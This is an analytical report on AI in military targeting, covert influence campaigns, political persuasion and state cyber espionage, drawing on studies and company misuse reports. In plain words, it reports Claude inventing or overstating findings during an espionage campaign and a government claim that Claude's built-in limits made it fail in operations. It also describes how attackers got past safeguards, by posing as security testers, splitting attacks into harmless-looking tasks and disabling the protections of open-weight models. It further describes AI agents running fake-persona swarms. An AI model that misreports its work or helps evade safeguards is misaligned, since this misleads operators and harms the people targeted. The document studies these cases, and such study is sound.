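The best argument that AI was important in Venezuela is that finding one man can be very hard. In December 1989 the United States invaded Panama with more than 20,000 troops, partly to seize its ruler, Manuel Noriega. He escaped on the first night, took refuge in the Vatican's embassy and did not surrender until 3 January 1990. In Caracas, American troops reached Maduro within minutes. Months of surveillance produce far more recordings, messages and images than analysts can study closely, and software that translates and sorts them could easily make a raid possible sooner.

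But other factors explain much of the difference. Reuters and the New York Times reported in January that the CIA had a source close to Maduro who could help track his movements. The troops had practised on a replica of his residence, and aircraft had suppressed Venezuela's air defences. If any of these had been missing, the raid might have failed however good the software was. The United States found Osama bin Laden in 2011 without language models, after years of work by analysts. Without AI, the same raid on Caracas would probably still have been possible, perhaps later or at greater risk.

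Ellis's statement that the raid needed cyber operations is consistent with this. The CIA was breaking into foreign networks long before it had language models, so it would still have had cyber intelligence without AI. That intelligence might have come more slowly or been less complete, but only the agency could say by how much.

There is firmer evidence that AI saves labour in targeting. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, describes exercises in which a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the output of a targeting cell that had employed roughly 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Exercises are more orderly than war, and other improvements since 2003 account for part of the reduction. Even a much smaller reduction would help explain how a staff could handle 2,000 targets in four days.

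In May, a government lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told judges that Claude's built-in limits made it a risk and had "caused the AI model to fail in real time". The government had an interest in saying so, and AFP's report of the hearing names no operation that failed as a result. If the claim is true, it suggests that the military was relying on the model at important moments but could sometimes manage without it.

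In Iran, the value of AI targeting depended on conventional force. Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences in the twelve-day war of June 2025, so American and Israeli aircraft met little resistance in 2026. A list of 2,000 targets is useful only to a country that can spare 2,000 munitions and has the aircraft or ships to deliver them. Without Maven, the two allies would probably have hit the same fixed sites in the first days, but needed more staff and taken longer to find mobile targets. Killing Khamenei depended on knowing where he would be on a particular morning. The New York Times reported that the CIA had learned of a meeting at his compound and told Israel, but how the CIA learned of it is not public.

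The case that AI changed who governed afterwards is weaker. Rodríguez cooperated with a country that had just seized her predecessor and could attack again, and American targeting software did not help her judge that threat. In Iran, faster targeting did not lead the security forces to change sides or give the opposition an organisation that could take over ministries. The clerics still had an assembly with the authority to name a successor, and enough armed men to enforce its choice.

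## How are states using AI in covert influence campaigns?

During Israel's twelve-day war on Iran in June 2025, more than 50 fake accounts on X urged Iranians to overthrow their government. Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) call the network PRISONBREAK in *We Say You Want a Revolution*. Four of the five researchers work at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats to civil society. PRISONBREAK had a clearer aim than most AI-assisted campaigns with a likely state sponsor.

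### The call to storm Evin prison

The accounts adapted their message to the war from day to day. On 15 June they told Iranians to withdraw their savings, and posted a video of a bank queue in which one body blurs and bends, a common flaw in AI-generated footage. From 20 to 22 June they asked people to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at eight each evening, an established form of protest in Iran. They also posted videos of neighbourhoods supposedly doing so. Some were other people's recordings, which the operators had cropped or given a new soundtrack.

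On 23 June, between 11:17 and 12:18 local time, Israeli aircraft bombed Evin, a Tehran prison notorious for its treatment of political prisoners. At 12:05 a PRISONBREAK account posted a video that seemed to show the prison's entrance exploding. Several international news outlets republished it as real, and BBC Persian later identified it as fake. From 12:36 PRISONBREAK accounts told people in Tehran to go to Evin and free the prisoners, saying the area was safe. Iranian authorities said the strikes killed 80 people.

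Fittarelli and colleagues argue that whoever ran the accounts probably knew about the strike in advance. The video appeared 48 minutes after the first bombs, which is weak evidence by itself because, as the researchers concede, a professional team could conceivably have made it in that time. But a second, carefully edited video followed within an hour of the last bomb, combining AI imagery with apparently real footage of officials abusing detainees. The two videos and the immediate switch to calls for a prison break together make preparation more likely.

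The researchers think the most likely sponsor is an Israeli agency or a contractor it closely supervised. They rate the likelihood of an American agency as medium-high and that of any other government as low. The accounts were active during Middle Eastern office hours, which makes American sponsorship less likely, and they promoted another AI-generated persona that advocated friendship between Israelis and Iranians. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, reposted the Evin video, but this is weak evidence because experienced journalists had also believed it. The researchers call their attribution inconclusive. X has registration data that might settle the matter, but it had not replied to them when they published.

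Few Iranians seem to have responded. Most of the posts calling people to Evin drew almost no reaction, although the second video had 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. The videos of evening chants had 20,000 to 60,000 views each, but the operators had placed posts in large X discussion groups and may have paid to promote them. Iran blocks X, so some viewers probably lived abroad. No crowd freed the prisoners, and Iranian security forces took control of the prison that afternoon. In Guatemala in 1954, false broadcasts frightened officers who already expected an American invasion, whereas PRISONBREAK asked unarmed people to walk to a building that aircraft had just bombed.

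### How far a campaign travels

Investigators often describe reach with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, published in 2020. It has six categories:

1. The material stays within one community on one platform.
2. It appears on several platforms without escaping its own circle, or reaches several communities on one platform.
3. It appears on several platforms, and several outside communities pick it up.
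4. Mainstream media repeat it.
5. Celebrities spread it.
6. It leads to a change of policy or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

The scale measures how far material travelled, not whether anybody believed it. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) similarly finds that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign propaganda, but that its effect on public opinion remains in question. Citizen Lab did not rate PRISONBREAK, but on reach alone the Evin video would qualify for Category Four because news outlets republished it. Most of the network's posts belong in Category Two.

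### Four state operations that used Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models describes nine influence operations, and the company found a state sponsor in four of them. One of these covers several Russian state media outlets, and its Moldovan case is the most relevant here.

| Target | Sponsor, in Anthropic's judgement | Claude's main tasks | Distribution | Breakout category |
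|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | Politology, a Russian organisation that grew out of the Wagner Group | Radio scripts, staff contracts, forged documents | FM radio, Telegram, local news outlets | Four |
| Moldova | Russian state media | Russian-language articles based on local news, polls and opposition posts | Telegram, the news agency RIA Novosti, allied sites | None given |
| Iranians and foreign audiences | Three Iranian state propaganda institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, invented personas | Iranian messaging apps, foreign social media | Three |
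| The Muslim Brotherhood and critics of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) over Sudan | UAE government officials | UN testimony, reports, files on politicians | About 300 fake accounts, a front organisation | Three |

The operation in the Central African Republic had the widest reach of the four, and it supported the government. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to write for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner mercenary group had set up in 2017. Claude also drafted contracts that required staff to be loyal to the president and to "Russia and its contingent", and scored journalists' articles to help decide whom to dismiss. The operator wanted to provoke the security forces into acting against real people by naming them as militants. Claude refused to name them, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. The station already had listeners before the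 operator used Claude, so the operation's Category Four rating reflects an FM transmitter and years of Russian investment more than anything AI added.

In Moldova, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to prepare articles for Russian-speaking readers. The same story then appeared in several Russian and Moldovan outlets, as if each had confirmed it independently. Before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025, the editor spread false and defamatory claims about President Maia Sandu. Anthropic found that one post, which matched Claude's output exactly, had about 2,000 views. Slightly altered versions of other headlines ran in RIA Novosti, which has a much larger audience. Sandu's party kept its majority, but that result doesn't show how many votes the articles changed. Anthropic's report covers operations the company disrupted from December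 2025 onwards, so the editor seems to have lost access only after the election.

The Iranian institutions used Claude more for planning and administration than for writing content. It drew up operating manuals, databases of targets and a detailed plan for the supreme leader's funeral. During the 2026 war, one of the three operations attributed invented claims to American research institutions, including the RAND Corporation. The planners hoped to publish in 20 languages, but Anthropic mainly observed the material on channels that already sympathised with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, many of them on apps that few people outside Iran use. A Category Three rating seems too high for such limited reach.

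The UAE operation was aimed at diplomats and legislators, an unusual audience. According to Anthropic, the operator copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation to publish human-rights reports, and profiled 18 members of the European Parliament. The operator also compiled files on UN investigators who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. UN experts have examined accusations that the UAE armed one side in Sudan's civil war, which the UAE denies. Claude wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as independent witnesses, with instructions that neither speech should mention the UAE.

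Anthropic's account is inconsistent about whether the ghost-written testimony was heard. Its summary of trends mentions testimony "delivered" in a live session of the council, but in its description of the case, the company says it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience. If diplomats did hear it, a few hundred listeners may have mattered more than a million views on X. The Breakout Scale would not register that effect unless the testimony led to some public reaction.

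### Contractors and exiles

Governments can also buy these services, which makes attribution harder. Anthropic traced one platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that used Claude to build tools for manipulating politics in Malaysia. The platform ran about a thousand fake X accounts and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. It combined census data with millions of voter records to find divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. One request was for a million artificial views on the Malaysian prime minister's account, but Anthropic does not say that he or his government paid for it. BBS tried to win a contract from Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two.

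A French advertising agency, LKM Company, ran a similar business for audiences on six continents. Its roughly 70 fake news sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes rewriting the same story with opposite political slants for different readers. Most of the articles drew little response, and Anthropic rated this operation Category Two as well. The sites often favoured the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo in its conflict with Rwanda. A paying customer would explain this bias, but Anthropic could not identify one and found no evidence that any government directed the work.

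Anthropic linked a Category Two operation to the People's Mojahedin Organisation of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group that wants to overthrow the Islamic Republic. At least four of the people involved worked for its political wing's media outlets. The operators used Claude to analyse about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know. They also collected material from more than 500 social media channels to profile people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history.

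Using AI to hold private conversations is more like searching for local allies than broadcasting. That search used to require an agent who knew the language and could spend hours on each contact. The Breakout Scale measures public spread, so it would miss a private conversation that won over an army officer. However, Anthropic reports no such recruit, and an exile group that can hold many conversations still has to persuade people to risk prison.

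### A false research centre and seven invented journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns that depended on people who seemed independent. In Latin America, Russian operators controlled a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the region's Indian diaspora. According to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the centre hired local people who apparently did its research in good faith. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, but also tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT to help forge "leaked" documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of these falsehoods spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

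OpenAI rated this operation Category Five, the highest rating of any it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). None of the five operations the company exposed in May 2024 scored above Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

AI probably explains little of the difference. The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. The evidence pointed towards Politology, which was behind the radio operation in Bangui and has years of experience and staff on the ground. OpenAI observed that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

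The operators of the Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and offered their articles to editors. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write the pitches. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in about a dozen mostly small or medium-sized outlets from July 2025 to October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, although far fewer people would have read any particular article. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

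NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared the efforts and concluded that stories in established outlets had apparently reached more people than fake accounts had. In 2024, LAist had quoted Nimmo as saying that operators struggle without "distribution systems" that put their material in front of people credibly. An editor who accepts an article provides both an audience and credibility, and the Iranian operators needed only a dozen such editors.

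### Accounts that AI agents run

In the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (September 2026) reported a much more automated method, in which groups in Iran, China and Israel used AI agents for every stage of a campaign. The operators downloaded Chinese open-weight models and, in most cases, turned off the safeguards. Hundreds of agents then opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts and coordinated their messages. American officials and security researchers, many of them anonymous, attributed the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to states and two Israeli campaigns to private companies.

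A syndicated version of the article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), adds that Iran's agents posed as ordinary Americans, posted memes against the Republican Party and tagged journalists and politicians. The accounts had nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of the year. That is an advance on networks with no followers, but followers may never read the posts, and some could have been fake. The officials and researchers called the campaigns crude.

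One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, disputes the account. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said it had tested the Chinese model DeepSeek for defensive research, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). He also said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments had not raised engagement much. If IntelEye did buy the accounts, the agents did not open them themselves. The agents posted material both for and against the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, before a national election. That pattern could come from an experiment or from an attempt to inflame an argument, and in either case real voters may have seen the posts without knowing their source.

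Evidence also suggests that most state operators have not adopted this method. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* tracked Russian and Chinese fake accounts on X and found that they halved their posts during 2024–2026. Each country had between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts throughout, with no major increase. The company concludes that operators are probably using AI to write better posts, not more of them. It counted only accounts that it recognised as fake, so it would miss agents that pass as people.

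Chinese operators have also used ChatGPT in less automated ways. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes accounts, probably in China, that generated comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. According to OpenAI's full report, the operators also asked for code to automate logging in to several platforms. They joined a real American debate under false names, and their effect is very hard to isolate because many Americans already held the view they promoted.

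### American campaigns

The United States also runs influence operations, though the best evidence about them comes from academics and journalists rather than AI companies. In 2022 the Stanford Internet Observatory and the research firm Graphika analysed well over 100 accounts linked to the Pentagon, which Twitter and Meta had removed. The accounts used AI-generated profile photos and sometimes spread wild rumours, including one that the bodies of Afghan refugees had come back from Iran with organs missing. Almost nobody engaged with the accounts, and the Pentagon ordered a review of its methods.

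Since then the military's contractors seem to have turned to advertising. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) traced seven news sites, most of them in foreign languages, to the same network. DiResta, who had worked on the 2022 study, found that General Dynamics Information Technology was running Google advertisements for all seven. The company was the contractor for the military's original programme of such sites, but this does not prove who controls the content. At least two of the sites disclose US government funding but do not mention the military, and their social media profiles do not mention the funding.

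The sites' main accounts on X had more than 67 million views in total. Entorno Diario, which was aimed at Latin America, received over 56 million from 227 posts, or about 250,000 per post. Its English-language account posted similar material and averaged 18 views per post. DiResta infers that somebody paid to promote the Spanish posts. PRISONBREAK's most popular chanting videos had about 60,000 views each. Paid promotion still appears to bring far more exposure than AI-generated posts can attract on their own, although paid views are not a sign of support and are hard to place on the Breakout Scale.

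The network's known use of AI is small. At least one site used an AI-generated newsreader on Instagram. Most of the reporting DiResta checked was accurate, with one major factual error in 42 articles. The slant came from the choice of subjects. About 70 per cent of Entorno Diario's recovered articles mentioned China, and none appeared to present its role in Latin America favourably. Another site, Pishtaz News, publishes articles in Farsi for Iranians about repression, economic distress and their government's weaknesses. If the purpose is to reduce support for that government, even entirely accurate articles count as destabilisation under the definition that covers Russian articles about Sandu.

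American agencies have shown interest in more deceptive methods too. Reuters reported in 2024 that Trump had authorised the CIA in 2019 to use false identities on Chinese social media to turn public opinion against the Chinese government. That campaign began before chatbots were widely available, and Reuters did not describe any use of AI. Also in 2024, The Intercept published a procurement document in which US special operations forces sought technology to create convincing fake internet users. The document does not show that anyone supplied the technology or used it against a foreign government.

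### Who gets caught

Anthropic and OpenAI can study only people who use their models. They often see an operation's plans and drafts, which social media companies do not, but Anthropic says it cannot see what happens once a campaign goes live. Neither company sees operators who run open-weight models, like those in the New York Times investigation. A competent intelligence service has good reason to use such models, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless operators.

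The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic prefers notable ones, which makes AI-assisted influence look more sophisticated than it usually is. But Anthropic sometimes closed accounts before a campaign found an audience, so the low ratings may understate what those campaigns would have achieved. Operators also distort the record, because propagandists who report to a superior want their work to look successful.

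None of the nine operations in Anthropic's report has an American sponsor, but this is poor evidence that American agencies do not use AI for influence. Anthropic supplies Claude to some of those agencies, and its investigators may be unable to see what officials do with it on classified systems, or may not treat this as misuse. OpenAI says its task is to disrupt covert interference by "authoritarian regimes and their proxies". It has also exposed an operation from Israel, but investigators who look mainly for authoritarian governments will find fewer campaigns by democratic ones.

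## Can AI persuasion swing a foreign election or start an uprising?

Only experiments can show with much confidence whether propaganda changes people's minds, however widely it spreads. Several large experiments since 2025 have found that a conversation with an AI model can shift political views considerably, at least for a while. Changing the votes of one or two people in a hundred can tip a close election, but an uprising needs people to risk prison or death, and usually needs soldiers to disobey orders.

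### What the experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and then rated it again. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, they moved 9.4 points on average towards the model's side. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points.

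The number of factual claims mattered most. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. The researchers also trained a second model to choose, from several draft replies, the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised a small open-weight model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model. A foreign intelligence service could therefore use a strongly persuasive model that no company can switch off.

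Of the claims the models made, 81 per cent were accurate, but the accuracy of one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to rely on information. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

Views on a policy are usually easier to change than votes. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the 2024 American experiment, with about 2,300 participants, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters moved 1.5 points towards Trump. In the 2025 Canadian and Polish experiments, voters moved about 10 points towards the candidate they had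 opposed. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. In all three countries, models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to a Nature Asia press summary (2025). Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, whereas a covert operator would hide that intent.

### What the 2026 studies added

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The models were more persuasive than the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the AI had to write at human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had been coached to compete against it. Participants were very bad at noticing false claims.

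When the same researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A sponsor would therefore do best to have its AI talk to voters shortly before the vote.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to a covert operation. The experiment divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the stealth chatbot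 moved opinion by 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

### How many voters would a campaign have to reach?

Suppose a campaign reaches a share *r* of voters and a share *e* of those switch from one main candidate to the other. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 2*re*. Overturning a two-point margin requires *re* to exceed 1 per cent. The campaign must reach more than a third of voters if 3 per cent of those it reaches switch, or more than a tenth if 10 per cent do.

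This is harder when persuasion fades. If only a share *k* of the switches lasts until polling day, the margin moves by 2*rek*. The table uses fading rates close to those in the British experiments.

| Share of those reached who switch | Reach needed without fading | Reach needed if 40% of the effect lasts | Reach needed if 14% lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33% of voters | 83% | Impossible |
| 10% | 10% of voters | 25% | 71% |

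These figures leave out counter-campaigning. They also need a realistic value for *e*. A ten-point shift on a 100-point scale does not mean that 10 per cent of people switch their vote, because someone whose liking for a candidate rises from 20 to 30 will probably still vote against that candidate.

The greatest obstacle may be getting voters to reply to a chatbot. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7 per cent of those it targeted replied. If it had texted the whole electorate and persuaded a tenth of those who replied to switch sides, the margin would have moved by about a third of a percentage point. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans bought about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence that the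 advertising was ineffective, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and the Republicans might have done even worse without it.

Very weak persuasion could matter if it reached enough people. If half a country's voters used a chatbot that a foreign state controlled, and one in a hundred of those users switched sides, the margin would move by one percentage point. Kalla's stealth result makes that rate conceivable for a policy question, although an experiment of this size can't easily distinguish such a small effect from zero. People are also less willing to change their minds about candidates than about policies.

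### What happened in real campaigns

The best field study of a foreign campaign concerns the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts before the 2016 US election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users repeatedly and worked out which Russian posts had probably appeared in their feeds. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure. Most of the exposure was among strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump. Users saw far more posts from news media and politicians than from the Russian accounts. The study found no meaningful relationship between seeing the Russian posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

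The study suggests that large totals of posts and views are poor evidence of influence, but it does not prove that Russia had no effect on the election. It did not cover Facebook or the Democratic Party emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked, and no survey of this size could rule out a tiny effect in a contest decided by fewer than 80,000 votes in three states. Its results fit Levin's small estimate for covert election help and DiResta's doubts about the effect of AI-assisted campaigns. Recorded Future likewise judged in *Russian Influence Assets Converge on Moldovan Elections* (2025), shortly before Moldova's vote, that the Russian operations it had tracked were unlikely to have shaped opinion much.

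Propagandists may have aims other than changing people's minds. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University describe tracking 11 stories that a Russian campaign had invented about the supposed luxuries of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Hardly anyone had previously mentioned him together with Cartier, for example, so they could track that story by counting how often the two names appeared together on X. On average, each story made up about 8 per cent of all discussion of Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared. Linvill argues that this can influence politicians who mistake what people are talking about for what they believe. The effect is real, but Zelenskyy is still in office, and the 8 per cent includes posts that mocked or debunked the stories.

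### Romania's annulled election

People often cite Romania as proof that an online campaign can swing an election. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round of the presidential election with about 23 per cent of the vote. On 4 December the president released intelligence documents that described some 25,000 TikTok accounts, which had become very active two weeks before the vote, and large payments to people who promoted Georgescu. He had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election.

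The court said that opaque and unlawful use of digital technology and AI, together with undeclared funding, had manipulated voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage. It did not establish that Russia was responsible or estimate how many votes had changed. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone.

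The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that tax investigators had traced part of the TikTok promotion to a campaign paid for by the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition. The party said it had ordered neutral material about voting. In September 2025 prosecutors described an extensive Russian influence effort and charged Georgescu over an alleged post-annulment plot against the constitutional order. He denies the allegation. But according to a 2026 report by Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee, TikTok had told the European Commission that it found no evidence of the 25,000-account network.

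There is good evidence of the undeclared promotion, and a Russian role is plausible. The evidence that AI persuaded Romanian voters is much weaker, because the published accounts mostly describe paid influencers and coordinated comments. It is not known how many votes any of this changed.

The crowded field made the election easier to disturb. Georgescu would have missed the runoff if about 350,000 of his voters, less than 4 per cent of the turnout, had stayed at home. The second- and third-placed candidates were fewer than 3,000 votes apart. A foreign sponsor in such a race only has to get its candidate into the top two, and can draw votes from several rivals at once. The annulment then left Romania without a newly elected president until May 2025, when Nicușor Dan won a new election from which the authorities had barred Georgescu. Many of Georgescu's supporters believed the state had stolen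 their votes. If a foreign state was behind the campaign, it destabilised Romania whether or not it changed the result.

### Swarms of AI personas

Some researchers think that past campaigns are a poor guide to future ones because people had to run them. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, Science, 2026) describes a possible successor. A swarm is a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal in different voices, and adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision. The agents could join many online communities, test thousands of messages, and repeat whatever worked.

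The argument is that many AI agents could together persuade people even if no single agent wins a debate. People often judge what is true or acceptable by what others seem to think, so a few hundred accounts posing as unconnected neighbours who all doubt the electoral commission could be more convincing than one eloquent stranger. Accounts that each write differently would also be harder to detect than older networks that posted identical text. Schroeder and colleagues attribute the Internet Research Agency's limited results partly to its human operators being slow and expensive. They do not treat the worst outcomes as certain, because platforms and users may adapt.

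A swarm would remove the labour shortage, but Eady and colleagues' results suggest that labour was only part of the problem, because the Russian accounts mostly reached people who already agreed with them. Even an agent with a good memory has to get sceptical strangers to follow it, and the agent-run accounts found so far have been crude. No published field study has measured a swarm's effect on an election. Experiments on one-to-one conversation cannot settle the question, because they do not test the effect of surrounding someone with a false majority for months.

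Propagandists can also reach people through the chatbots they already consult. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Democratic Senate nominee, James Talarico, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, describes fake local news sites covering 14 US states, full of repetitive statements about which candidate was better on housing or taxes. Few humans would read such pages, but the search engine Perplexity listed one as the first source for an answer. Nobody has publicly identified the sponsor. Propagandists using this method don't need to get voters to reply, because the voters start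 the conversation. It is probably most useful in local races with little other online coverage.

### Why uprisings are different

In an election, a small change in opinion produces a roughly proportional change in votes, but revolts do not follow this pattern. Kuran (1991), in *Now Out of Never*, argues that many people in communist Eastern Europe had hidden their hostility to their governments for years because opposing them alone was dangerous. In 1989, growing crowds showed them that others shared their hostility. Where a government is already widely hated, more persuasion adds little, because what people lack is confidence that others will act.

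*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the example of 100 people, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person will riot alone, the next needs one other rioter, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 riot. If the second person needs two others instead of one, the riot stops with a single participant. The two crowds have almost identical opinions, so a foreign sponsor could not tell which one it was dealing with, even from an accurate survey.

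AI could fake the signs that others are ready to act, as PRISONBREAK did with videos of Iranians supposedly chanting from their balconies. But people in those neighbourhoods could check by listening from their windows at eight o'clock. Even true information about other people's plans can backfire. Before a 2016 democracy march in Hong Kong, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues told some university students how many of their fellow students planned to attend. *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019) reports that students who learned that more planned to attend than they had thought became less likely to go, perhaps because they felt less needed.

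González (2020), in *Collective Action in Networks*, found the opposite among Chilean pupils in 2011, who became more likely to skip school on protest days when more than half of their social network did so. The two studies differ in country, risk and type of protest, so they do not refute each other. However, the Chilean pupils were responding to people they knew, and it would be hard to achieve the same influence with a swarm of fake accounts posing as strangers.

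A large crowd still has to face the police and the army. *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (Bellin, 2012) compares the Arab uprisings of 2011. The Tunisian and Egyptian armies declined to crush the protests, while the core of the Syrian army fought for President Bashar al-Assad. Bellin attributes much of the difference to the officers' own interests. Many Syrian commanders shared Assad's Alawite faith and owed him their careers, so they expected to lose everything if he fell. A chatbot that improved their opinion of the protesters would not have changed that expectation.

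Deception may be more likely to work in a coup. *Seizing Power* (Singh, 2014) argues that most officers in a coup want above all to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they have already won, hoping to make it true. The deception can work even if its effect soon fades, because the officers only have to believe the announcement for a few hours. A forged video of senior generals changing sides could have a similar effect, as the false broadcasts did in Guatemala in 1954.

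Officers can usually telephone one another to check, though, and a living leader can deny a fake. In March 2022 hackers placed a fake video of Zelenskyy on a Ukrainian news channel's website, in which he appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. He quickly posted a real video denying it, and the army went on fighting.

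## How much damage can AI-run cyber operations do to a government?

A foreign state that cannot win over a population or its army may try to break the systems the government runs on, such as tax records, payrolls, telephone networks and the power grid. AI agents have done much of the work in at least two intrusion campaigns with suspected state sponsors. Both were espionage, and no AI-run attack is publicly known to have stopped a government from functioning.

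### Two espionage campaigns

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The report gives no technical evidence for the link to the Chinese state, so outsiders cannot check it. The group chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

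The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a way into a network, and a person then took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the next step. But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

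The second campaign was run by the Russian-linked operator whose AI agents rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it. According to Anthropic, the operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and drone manufacturers. AI helped extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The operator also took over the central account server of a North African government's technology authority and copied more than 300,000 national identity records.

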